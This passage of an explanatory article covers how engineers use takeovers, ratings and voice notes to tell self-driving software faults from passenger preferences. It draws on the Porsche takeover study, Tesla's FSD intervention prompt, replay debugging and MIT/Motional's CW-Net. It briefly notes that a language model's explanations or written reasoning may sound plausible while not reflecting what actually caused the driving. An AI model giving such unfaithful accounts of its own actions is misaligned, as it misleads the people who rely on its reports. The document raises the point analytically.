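# Using human feedback to debug self-driving cars and learn what passengers prefer

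## What human feedback can change in a self-driving car

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake based on data from cameras and other sensors. People still correct it, for example when a driver presses the brake, a passenger complains about a curve, or a remote employee responds to a stopped vehicle's request for help. Human-in-the-loop feedback is any such signal that engineers use to change how the system drives. It can reveal a fault, meaning behaviour that is wrong for every passenger because the system misperceived, mispredicted or misjudged the situation. It can also reveal a preference, meaning one person's ranking of acceptable ways to drive.

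Passengers can find it hard to tell a software fault from a driving style they dislike. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard as it nears a junction and the passenger says "too sharp". The software may have detected a cyclist who was not there, or it may have detected a real cyclist and planned a much harder stop than necessary. Or the stop may have been sensible, and this passenger dislikes firm braking. Each case needs a different fix, but the comment alone is not enough to identify which one occurred.

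Something similar happened to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate sudden braking in Zoox vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. The stops looked alike, but Zoox reported two separate defects. The software could react overcautiously when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk (Claims Journal, 2025). It could also wrongly anticipate a collision and brake when a motorcyclist came up fast from behind, a situation listed in the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025). Braking is one of the worst responses to a vehicle approaching fast from behind. Investigators had identified the hard stops using thresholds such as the rate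 of deceleration. Such thresholds don't explain why a car braked, and they miss gentler stops that a nervous passenger still hates.

### From sensor data to motion

In the older, modular design, separate programs handle separate parts of the job. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the car is. A perception module finds the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. A planning module generates a path, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. For the cyclist at the junction, the perception module might output a box labelled "cyclist", and the prediction module might output a line that crosses the car's lane in two seconds. The planning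 module might then plan a stop short of the crosswalk, and the control layer would set the brake pressure to achieve it.

Feedback can enter at each of these points. A data labeller can mark a recorded frame as containing no cyclist, and engineers can retrain perception on it. They can correct the forecast using a recording of where the cyclist really went. If someone complains about firmness, they can change one setting in the planner or the controller without altering the rest. Diagnosis is easier because engineers can inspect what each module passed to the next, but a mistake in one module can also cause mistakes in later ones. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Improving one module may also do little for the car's driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented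 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception modules may optimise detection scores that bear only weakly on planning. A team could correct a thousand mislabelled cyclists and raise its score without much changing how the car brakes.

An end-to-end model is a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. Training adjusts every layer according to the quality of the final driving. The trained network is the car's policy, the rule that turns what the car senses into what it does. An early example, ALVINN, which Kapse dates to 1989, used a network with 29 hidden units to steer from a small camera image and a laser range finder. End-to-end models now operate at a larger scale. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

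In this kind of training, the model first learns to imitate recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for larger safety margins, smoother speed and fewer interventions, with extra attention to rare situations. An intervention, or takeover, is a moment when a person overrides the automated system. Interventions are useful for training because they mark stretches of driving worth studying without anyone having to label every frame. But an intervention shows only that something displeased the driver around that moment. It doesn't show whether the car failed at detecting objects, forecasting their movement or choosing what to do, and the network has no separate modules that engineers could check for the fault.

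Many systems fall between the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, trains end to end but that also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Waymo also uses a "Critic" model to search driving logs for poor behaviour, so it can look for faults without waiting for passengers to complain.

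A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, so people can influence its driving with words. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that passenger instructions from a dataset called doScenes measurably changed the paths that the OpenEMMA model planned, though phrasing and clarity affected the result. Text can also serve as a training target. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) retrains a VLA on takeovers, correcting both its language and its actions, and adds language labels for the frames just before each takeover. The "expert" who takes over appears to be a program rather than a person, since its internal logic supplies the text labels. Improving a model's language does not guarantee that it will drive better. The survey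 *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control among the field's core challenges.

### Scoring two ways round a curve

Suppose now that the car has perceived everything correctly and only taste is in question. Researchers usually write taste down as a reward function, a score for a stretch of driving. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use the common linear form:

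r(x, u) = θᵀφ(x, u)

Here x is the state of the car and the road, u is the car's action, φ is a list of measured features, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, that represents one person's preference. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products. Adding up the results over a trajectory gives its score. The driving experiments used seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

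Three features are enough to show the effect: speed, sideways acceleration and braking. A car approaches a bend of 50 m radius at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and has 30 m to slow down. It can take the bend at 12 m/s or at 8 m/s. The sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius, and the braking follows from the change in speed over 30 m. Because the units differ, the example divides each feature by its largest value in the data, as *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) does. Those values are assumed here to be 16 m/s for speed and 4 m/s² for both accelerations.

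| Feature | Bend at 12 m/s | Bend at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sideways acceleration | 2.88 m/s², scaled to 0.72 | 1.28 m/s², scaled to 0.32 |
| Braking before the bend | 0.87 m/s², scaled to 0.22 | 2.20 m/s², scaled to 0.55 |

Speed counts in a path's favour and the two accelerations count against it. Three invented passengers, each with different weights, then get these scores:

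| Passenger | Weights (speed, sideways, braking) | Score at 12 m/s | Score at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.26** | 0.13 |
| Dislikes sideways force | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.33 | **−0.20** |
| Dislikes braking | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | **−0.13** | −0.29 |

The hurried passenger gets the fast bend, and the one who dislikes sideways force gets the slow bend. Less obviously, the passenger in the last row, who cares mostly about gentle braking, also gets the fast bend, because slowing to 8 m/s takes about two and a half times the deceleration that the fast bend needs. On this road, a passenger who says "too sharp" could want the car to slow down more or to slow down less.

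The 30 m distance also matters. If the car had begun to slow 80 m before the bend, it could have reached 8 m/s by braking at only about 0.8 m/s², with almost no conflict between gentle braking and gentle cornering. So what looks like a passenger's preference here may partly result from the planner braking too late.

Weights can also express only what the features measure. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) hypothesizes that a typical hand-written set of features can produce reasonable driving but cannot fully describe a driver's preferences. Engineers also can't simply copy the weights from the way a person drives. In simulator studies for the dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu found that people wanted a car that was significantly more defensive than their own driving. Finally, changing the weights can't correct a false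 detection. If the car brakes for a cyclist who isn't there, a heavier penalty on braking would soften that stop, but it would also soften the stop for a real cyclist.

### Who gives the feedback

What a person can override depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, while at Level 2 a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains, the user must be ready to take over when the vehicle requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, no user has to be. A Level 4 car, such as one of today's Waymo robotaxis, can drive without a user ready to take over only within its operational design domain, which is the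 roads, speeds and weather it is designed for.

The supervising driver of a Level 2 car has the most power over it. They watch the road, feel the car move and can override it at once with the pedals or the wheel. Tesla's supervised system is Level 2 even though the car can drive the whole trip, because the driver remains responsible. A robotaxi passenger also feels the car move, but has no driving role and may be looking at a phone when the car jolts. Passengers can give feedback only through speech and ratings.

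Remote assistants work from camera images and other data sent over a network, so they cannot feel the car's motion. They mostly answer requests from the car. According to Waymo (2024), its staff may propose a path, which the car evaluates while staying in control of the driving. Companies set different limits on what remote assistants may do, as their 2026 letters to US Senator Edward Markey show. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its specialists give only information and advice. Tesla lets riders request help over two-way audio, and its operators can drive a vehicle directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

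Advice can still determine what a car does. According to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo says the car may reject advice and remains in charge. The safety engineer Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a human who supplies the colour of a traffic light is already performing part of the driving task. Whatever the legal definition, the Austin case supports him on the practical point, because the assistant's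 wrong answer changed the car's behaviour.

Test engineers and data labellers are less directly involved in the ride. Unlike a passenger, an engineer can replay a scene, inspect the software's intermediate outputs and change the code, but may have forgotten how the car feels to a newcomer. A labeller works from recorded frames and cannot override the car during the drive, but the labels affect what later versions of the software detect.

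These people also differ in when they speak. May Mobility, a shuttle operator, has its remote agents suggest driving choices or approve choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Their answers are easy to interpret because each one responds to a known question. Nobody could approve every action this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. A car at 12 m/s also travels 12 m for every second it waits for an answer. Complaining only when dissatisfied takes far less attention, but it makes silence ambiguous, since a quiet passenger may be content, asleep, or unaware that anyone would listen. Outsiders also don't know how often remote assistants intervene, since all seven companies covered by the Office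 of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose it.

### One passenger or the whole fleet

Companies usually repair a fault in every car that has it. Zoox updated all 258 affected vehicles by November 7, 2024. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that in July 2026 the company updated all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads after one empty robotaxi braked hard in heavy smoke. Waymo's recall over school buses covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had notified NHTSA of it a month before the Austin incident. The car in Austin had stopped correctly before the assistant answered, so better bus detection alone would not have prevented what followed.

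A personal change adjusts how the car drives for one rider without changing the shared system. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) describes a test on a real car in which spoken instructions adjusted the controller. After direct instructions, people took over on 5.56% of trips, compared with 19.44% with the default controller. After indirect remarks, the rates were 8.33% and 36.11%. Because the default controller did not respond to requests, the experiment is stronger evidence that responding to riders helps than that the system captured their preferences precisely.

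Confusing faults with preferences has unequal consequences. If engineers treat a fault as a preference, one passenger gets softer braking while every other car keeps braking for cyclists who are not there. Engineers who treat a preference as a fault change the braking of the entire fleet because one person dislikes firm stops, and this affects even the stops that have to be firm.

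## Collecting feedback and separating faults from preferences

The way engineers collect feedback limits what they can learn from it. A brake press shows almost exactly where and when someone objected, but not why. A passenger who calls customer support may explain the reason at length, but engineers may then have to find the moment in the ride's log. The table compares the main channels.

| Channel | What engineers learn | When it arrives | What it costs the person |
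|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by pedal or steering wheel | Where the person objected, and in which direction | Just after the behaviour | Effort and attention, and a seat with controls |
| Set-speed change | The speed the person wants on this stretch | Within seconds | One push of a lever |
| Voice note | The reason and the behaviour the person wanted | Seconds to minutes later | Some attention while driving |
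| Rating after the ride | Overall satisfaction | At the end of the trip | One tap |
| Support call | A detailed account of one event | Minutes to days later | So much effort that mild complaints rarely arrive |
| Physiological signals | Stress or workload, without a cause | Within seconds | Sensors on or facing the body, and some privacy |

Simulator studies often time drivers from the car's request to take over. Drivers who override a Level 2 car voluntarily get no such request, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) times their first action relative to the disengagement recorded in the car's log. The behaviour that prompted the takeover came shortly before that action, so engineers who replay only what follows the log entry would miss the car's mistake. In *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit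 Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) also observed drivers pressing the pedals considerably harder than necessary out of dissatisfaction. A takeover therefore shows whether someone wanted to go faster or slower more reliably than it shows by how much.

Heart rate and similar signals need no action from the person, so they are attractive for passengers who stay quiet. *Predicting takeover performance* combined heart rate, skin response and eye tracking with data on the traffic and the scenario. Its best model predicted whether a driver would take over well or badly with 84.3% accuracy, but its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was only 64.0%. How well a driver takes over also doesn't show whether a passenger likes the ride, and a passenger's pulse can rise for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. At most, such signals might help engineers choose which moments to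 replay.

### Drivers who explained every takeover

For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they took over. Earlier researchers had tried to infer the reasons from recordings, but often found that one recording could fit several. Porsche lent test cars to employees for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. The cars had a Level 1 function that controls speed and leaves steering to the driver. It takes speed limits and road shape from a map, slows for curves and roundabouts, and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

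After each intervention, drivers tapped a phone on the windscreen and said what they had done, where, why, and what they would have preferred. Schwager chose speech over a touchscreen menu because it distracts drivers less and doesn't restrict their reasons in advance. Of 26 participants, 17 supplied usable data. They drove 4,334 km and intervened more than 3,300 times, about once every 1.7 minutes. The researchers then turned the voice notes into labels and grouped them. These shares give each driver equal weight:

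| Reason | Share | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | More speed on a straight road or in a roundabout |
| Situation the function does not handle | 27.7% | Giving way, stopping at a red light |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | A missed vehicle ahead, a wrong speed limit |
| Unintended, unknown or other | 6.0% | Touching a control by mistake |

Only the wrong input data clearly counts as a fault. In one example, the function mistook a car parked at the roadside for the vehicle ahead. Failing to stop at a red light would be a grave fault in a robotaxi, but this function wasn't designed to stop at red lights, so the proportions don't carry over to driverless cars. The participants also worked in Porsche's driver assistance department and knew both the function and the route well.

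The most common preference was for a different speed on straight roads, and in about 85% of those cases the driver went above the legal limit. Other drivers sped up because the car had the limit wrong, which is a fault. According to Schwager, annotators could not tell these cases apart from the car's recorded signals and had to rely on the voice note. Without it, engineers could mistake a map error for a preference for speeding.

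The controls may also partly explain why drivers mostly sped the car up. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) explains that the function resumes by itself when the driver releases the accelerator, but the driver has to switch it back on after braking. Asking for less speed is therefore more trouble than asking for more. Another reason is that the function never exceeds the speed limit on its own.

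Schwager and colleagues found that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. The rank correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60, where −1 would mean a perfectly inverse order. All 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they needed to intervene less. The correlation was −0.53 for situations within the function's operational design domain and −0.32, not statistically significant, for situations outside it. The researchers suggest that drivers forgive a function for failing in situations it wasn't designed to handle. That is plausible, but 17 people are too few to show that the two correlations really differ. The study also can't establish whether intervening made drivers less satisfied or less satisfied drivers intervened more.

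### Tesla's mandatory prompt

Tesla asks far more drivers a similar question and accepts much shorter answers. Since 2023, drivers using its supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) have been able to send a voice note after taking over. An on-screen prompt also asked why they had taken over, and disappeared after a few seconds if they ignored it. FSD v14.3.2 changed this in late April 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, the new prompt stayed on the screen, even in Park, until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note. Tesla did not announce the change and added it to the release notes afterwards.

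Tesla then revised the prompt twice in quick succession. The first version offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Owners said they had no good way to report a routing problem, and Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. The next version, in software update 2026.2.9.10, asked "Why did you intervene?" and offered Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. It was smaller and no longer blocked controls such as the climate settings. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who was glad to be able to answer later. Ro (2026) reported in mid-May, in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, that drivers still couldn't dismiss the prompt. The quickest way to clear it was to double-tap the microphone button on the steering wheel, which sent Tesla an empty voice note.

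The main safety objection is that the prompt appears straight after a takeover, when the driver may still be dealing with whatever went wrong. Drivers can respond to the smaller window later, which weakens the objection, but it stays on the screen and may still draw their eyes from the road. Electrek and Ro both base this argument on the design, without measurements of where drivers look.

The other objection is that the answers may not reflect why drivers took over. Several drivers told Electrek that they tap any option to clear the screen, because the categories often don't fit. Some takeovers involve no complaint. In an example from Wheelfront, an owner who takes over to back into a driveway and get closer to the charger must still give a reason.

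The four labels also mix different kinds of information. Critical refers to how serious an event was, Navigation to a part of the system, and Preference to a cause. If a car brakes for a cyclist who isn't there, one driver may choose Discomfort and another Critical, and engineers couldn't learn from either label that the detection was false. A driver writing for Teslarati suspected that people would categorise the same takeover differently, and proposed more concrete labels such as "Traveling Too Fast" and "Incorrect Maneuver". The Porsche study had less of this problem because drivers described the situation, the reason and the desired behaviour separately.

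Even a modest share of random taps can distort the rarest category. Suppose that 5% of takeovers are truly critical, and that drivers answer 20% of prompts at random among the four labels. Out of 1,000 takeovers, 50 are critical. The 800 honest answers include 40 of these. The 200 random answers add another 50 Critical labels, a quarter of 200. Tesla would record 90 critical takeovers, or 9%, when the true figure is 5%. With p for the true share and r for the share of random answers:

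recorded share = (1 − r)p + r/4 = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09

Fewer than half of the 90 would be real. These would be the 40 honest reports and, on average, 2.5 that drivers labelled correctly by luck. Drivers would mislabel another 7.5 critical takeovers, on average. If Tesla knew r, it could solve the formula for p and correct the total, but it still wouldn't know which of the 90 recordings to examine first.

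The 20% is an assumption, since the reports of random tapping are anecdotes. Real random taps are probably not spread evenly across the buttons. A driver in a hurry may hit the nearest one, and drivers may hurry most just after a dangerous moment. Tesla could estimate how common random tapping is by checking how often drivers choose Critical for harmless manoeuvres, such as parking nearer a charger. An empty voice note is better data than a random tap because engineers can see that it contains no answer. A dismiss button would also show them that the driver chose not to answer.

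Outsiders can't yet tell how much the mandatory answers have improved the driving. Electrek's writer had reported problems at particular junctions over several years and saw some improve in later updates, though other drivers or Tesla's own tests may have found the same problems. Tesla released FSD v14.3.3 on June 3, 2026. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* (2026) lists an upgraded reinforcement learning stage among the changes, but it's unclear whether the labels played any part in it.

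### Inferring the reason from the car's data

Few owners would want to explain an intervention every 1.7 minutes, so Schwager trained a classifier to infer the reason from data the car already records. The inputs include the speed, the pedals, the distance to the nearest roundabout or turn, and whether the car was following another vehicle, all recorded during the intervention and for several seconds before and after it. The training set was 3,195 pedal interventions, labeled using the voice notes.

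The best model had an F1 score of 77.7% when choosing among 29 detailed reasons. It reached 92.1% on the easier task of deciding whether an intervention was relevant to adjusting the function's speed. On that task, a crude rule that counts every accelerator press as relevant and every brake press as irrelevant scores 75.1%. The model was still weak on braking. When drivers slowed for a turn because they preferred a lower speed, it identified the reason correctly in 51% of cases and mistook it for giving way to traffic in 34%. The recorded signals contained nothing about crossing vehicles, so the two looked almost the same. Schwager proposes adding data on the surrounding traffic, and notes that the classifier has not been tested beyond these 17 drivers.

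The 92.1% does not measure success in separating faults from preferences, because the relevant group includes both drivers who wanted to exceed a correct speed limit and drivers who were correcting a wrong one. They are grouped together because the same remedy, a new speed at that place for that driver, would satisfy either. But that remedy would leave the wrong limit in every other car.

Some faults show up in the car's signals. If the map gives a lower speed limit than the road actually has, the car slows down and the driver presses the accelerator. Trained annotators could recognise this without a voice note. The classifier placed all 63 such cases in the relevant group, but identified the exact reason in only 67% of them. Comparing the map with the limits that the car's camera reads could therefore give engineers a list of suspect places before anyone complains.

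Skipping the sorting step also causes problems for the driver. In a simulator study, Schwager and colleagues let a function that adapts to its driver learn from every intervention, including accidental ones. Affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what the car had wrongly learned.

### A sorting procedure

Neither a driver's label nor a classifier's guess is enough to decide between a fault and a preference. Engineers can combine them with a replay and with other people's behaviour by asking four questions in order:

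1. Was anyone in danger, or did the car break a rule? If so, engineers treat the case as a suspected fault whatever label the driver chose. They investigate at once instead of waiting for more complaints.
2. Does a replay show that the car had a wrong belief about the road? A missed vehicle or a false speed limit is a fault even if only one person objected and called it a preference.
3. Do other people object at the same place? If most do, engineers should suspect the map or the default driving style and consider a change for everyone.
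4. Does this person object repeatedly? If so, and the first three answers are no, engineers can treat the objection as a preference and adjust the car for that person.

Engineers should check feedback for danger and broken rules first, because a single case can justify action. They need to find out whether the car broke a rule, since the driver may have intervened to break one. Suppose a driver speeds up on a straight road where the car is holding 70 km/h. If the replay shows a 100 km/h sign, the car had the wrong limit and engineers should correct the map for the fleet. If the sign shows 70, the driver wanted to speed, and the company still has to decide whether to grant that preference.

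The last two questions need careful counting. In one of Schwager's examples, a driver pressed the accelerator three times in a single roundabout, and Schwager counts this as one intervention. He also leaves out trips on which the driver could not have objected, for example because a slow vehicle ahead kept the car from speeding up. Drivers may also have objected on some passes without intervening, since they intervened less on their first commute than on later ones, and other research suggests that people put up with small annoyances.

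Comparing drivers requires data from many of them on the same road. In the Porsche data, 76.7% of the 1,666 places had been driven by only one person, and only 31 by five or more. At one of those 31, a roundabout, five drivers had sped up on 93.75% of passes. Schwager considered even this too little evidence for changing the map for everyone. A common complaint may still not justify a fleet-wide change. At roundabouts in general, for example, drivers sped up on 66.3% of passes but left the speed alone on 32.3%.

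Individual drivers were more predictable at particular places than across all roads of one kind. Someone might speed up in a few curves on the way to work but not in the others. Schwager examined 1,185 combinations of driver and place, each with at least three usable passes. A driver counted as consistent at a place after intervening on at least two thirds of the passes there, and as content after intervening on no more than a quarter.

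| Behaviour at a place | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Intervened consistently | 29.2% |
| Intervened rarely or never | 59.2% |
| Inconsistent | 11.6% |

He also reports that 84% of the preference-based interventions at these places came from consistent combinations. That figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because places with many interventions contribute most of the total. If drivers had tossed a coin on each of three passes, 75% of their interventions would still have fallen at "consistent" places. The low share of inconsistent combinations is better evidence, because coin-tossing would have made at least 37.5% of combinations inconsistent, more than three times the observed figure. So drivers did have habits at particular places, but three passes are too few to establish any one habit, since a coin-tossing driver would pass the two-thirds test half the time.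 Schwager recommends larger samples and stricter thresholds before changing customers' cars.

Some cases will stay ambiguous after all four questions. For example, a driver may brake before the same turn on two trips out of four, with no record of whether another car was coming. Engineers should then mark the reason as unknown, keep the recording, and leave the case on the list of possible faults. They should not change the car's behaviour until more trips or better traffic data explain the braking. If one answer from the driver would explain it, the car can ask after the trip.

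## Tracing a complaint to the part of the system that caused it

After engineers confirm a fault, they have to find the part of the software that produced it. They start with the car's log, which holds the sensor data and, in a modular system, the messages between modules. They replay the log through the software version the car was running that day and check that the fault reappears. Then they change one input or intermediate result at a time and replay the log again to see which change removes the bad behaviour.

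Each change should replace a suspect value with the correct one. Making the planner ignore every vehicle would keep it from stopping for a phantom vehicle, but would reveal little about what had gone wrong, because the planner wouldn't stop for real vehicles either.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes to a halt on a quiet street and the passenger reports that it "stopped for nothing". The log contains three possible causes:

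- Perception reported a stopped vehicle 20 m ahead, but the camera images show an empty lane.
- Prediction forecast that a woman on the pavement would step into the road, but she walked on.
- A recent update raised the clearance that the planner keeps from parked cars from 0.8 m to 1.0 m, and one parked van left only 0.9 m.

Engineers replay each version ten times, because small differences in timing can change what the software does. The results here are invented:

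| Change | Replays that still end in a stop |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Delete the vehicle that wasn't there | 0 of 10 |
| Replace the forecast with the woman's real path | 10 of 10 |
| Restore the 0.8 m clearance | 10 of 10 |

The car would not have stopped without the phantom vehicle. Engineers can check whether the phantom alone is enough to cause a stop by inserting it into the recording of a trouble-free drive. Then they investigate why the perception system reported it. If the phantom disappears when they mask a shop window in the camera image, the system probably misclassified a reflection as a vehicle, and they know which kind of example to collect for retraining.

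Other results would be harder to interpret. If the car still stopped when engineers made each change alone, two of the causes might each have been enough to stop it, and engineers would have to remove them in pairs. Three possible causes give only eight combinations, but ten give 1,024, so engineers usually need to rule out the implausible ones first. Two changes might also each prevent the stop, because the planner adds up several small risks and brakes when the total passes a threshold. Fixing either error would then end the complaints about this street but leave the other error in the software.

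Replay is also limited because, once the altered software drives on where the real car stopped, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen. A simulator can fill in what is missing, but its other road users behave as its designers assumed they would. This matters less for an unwanted stop than for a collision, because the decision to brake comes before the replayed drive diverges from the recorded one.

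### Automating the search

Researchers have automated parts of this procedure. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a tool that analyzes an accident by varying the physical scene and the software's settings to find the object that triggered it and the setting that was wrong. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) presents a tool that traces a driving violation to one component and one of the messages it sent. On a benchmark of real bugs and deliberately inserted faults, this tool identified the right component every time. It sometimes picked a message sent close in time to the faulty one instead, which the researchers suspect was due to random differences between runs. Every case in the benchmark had a known bug, but a passenger's complaint may not be caused by a bug.

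Rebuilding a scene in simulation takes work, so other tools start from recordings. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for using them to analyse the causes of accidents. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) applies the idea to vague fault reports about heavy vehicles, and ranks possible causes from the incident recording without rerunning anything. The ranking helps engineers decide what to examine first, but they still have to test the top-ranked cause. The paper also cites an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, where failures often involved several communicating components even when programmers could fix the bug in a single file. So the code that engineers repair may explain only part of a failure.

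Asking an AI model for the cause is a more questionable shortcut. *CorrectAD* (2025), a system for improving end-to-end planners, gives a model the planned path and video from six viewpoints, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. All three options are outside the car, so the model can't answer that the planner saw everything correctly but chose badly. Its answer may help engineers pick new training scenes, but nobody has tested it by changing the suspected cause to see whether the collision goes away.

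### Concepts inside a black-box planner

An end-to-end network doesn't produce a "stopped vehicle" message that engineers could delete. They can alter the camera images, but they can't easily inspect how the network processed them. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to add a readable step between the images and the driving decision.

CW-Net is a classifier that the researchers insert into the middle of an existing machine-learning planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". CW-Net converts the planner's internal representation of a scene into these concepts, which the planner's last stage must use to choose a path. A display shows the concepts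 to the person in the car in real time. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding it wouldn't make the driving worse. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the resulting system's driving capability differs from that of leading planners by under 1%.

Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the research, calls the explanations "causally faithful". He means that the final stage acts only on the concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept caused it and the display can show which one. When a language model describes a manoeuvre afterwards, its explanation can be plausible even if the reasons it gives had no influence on the driving. The same may be true of the reasoning that some driving models write out before they act.

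The team tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. The car used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. Once, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which ruled out that explanation. This was the same kind of test as changing something in a replay, but with a real car. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

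In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist each time, and the operator thought the planner was reacting to the cyclist. According to the display, it was not, and MIT News reports that its planned path would have led to a collision. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. After learning this, the operator took more care around the cyclist. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier instead of relying on the planner.

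In larger online studies, people without special expertise predicted what the car would do in situations recorded in Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved their predictions. These studies are better evidence about passengers than the cone and cyclist cases, which involved a professional and a planner with known gaps. Predicting the car's behaviour is easier than correcting it. A safety driver who knows that the car stops for phantom vehicles can be ready for the next one, but an engineer still has to find out why the planner detects them.

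CW-Net's explanations are faithful only in a limited sense. The concept "stopped vehicle" accurately described what the planner was acting on, but it was wrong about the road and didn't explain why the planner made the mistake. In the cyclist case, the display explained the planner while a different system was stopping the car. Because CW-Net imitates the original planner, its explanations apply to the version with CW-Net inside, and to the original only as far as the two behave alike. The final stage also receives each concept as a number, and a network could in principle encode information in that number beyond what the label describes. Engineers can check for this by setting a concept to zero in a replay. If "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the stop, the car should then drive on.

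### Correcting the reason as well as the action

If people can read a model's reasons, they can also correct them. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues developed an early version of this idea for driving in three papers. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) trained one network to predict a car's speed changes and steering from dashcam video, and another to write sentences such as "the car slows down because it is approaching an intersection". The researchers pushed the two networks to focus on the same parts of the image, so that the sentences would relate to what had influenced the driving. But the training sentences came from people who had watched recordings of human drivers and inferred their reasons, so the text could give a good reason for a person to slow down without accurately describing why the network did.

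*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) let people advise the model on what to do, such as slow down, or where to look, such as at a pedestrian on the right. The model predicted human driving better with advice than without it. To spare people from repeating the same advice on every trip, *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (2020) trained a model to generate its own observation and response, such as seeing a pedestrian crossing and therefore stopping. It matched or outperformed earlier models at predicting the car's controls. Both papers mainly compared predictions with recorded human driving, which is a much easier test than actual driving, where each mistake changes what the car encounters next.

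Explanatory interactive learning makes the correction more precise. The model shows a person its answer and the cues it used, and the person can approve the answer but mark a cue the model should not have used. Teso and Kersting introduced the method under this name in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019).

A small example shows why correcting the answer alone may not be enough. Suppose that in the training recordings, traffic cones appear only around stopped maintenance trucks. A simple model calculates how hard to brake:

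braking = a × cone + b × truck

Each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the correct braking is 1 whenever there is a truck. Cones and trucks always appear together in training, so the model gets every training scene right whether a and b are both 0.5 or a = 0 and b = 1. The two versions differ only on new roads where one object appears without the other. With equal weights, the car brakes at half strength for a cone without a truck and, more dangerously, for a truck without cones.

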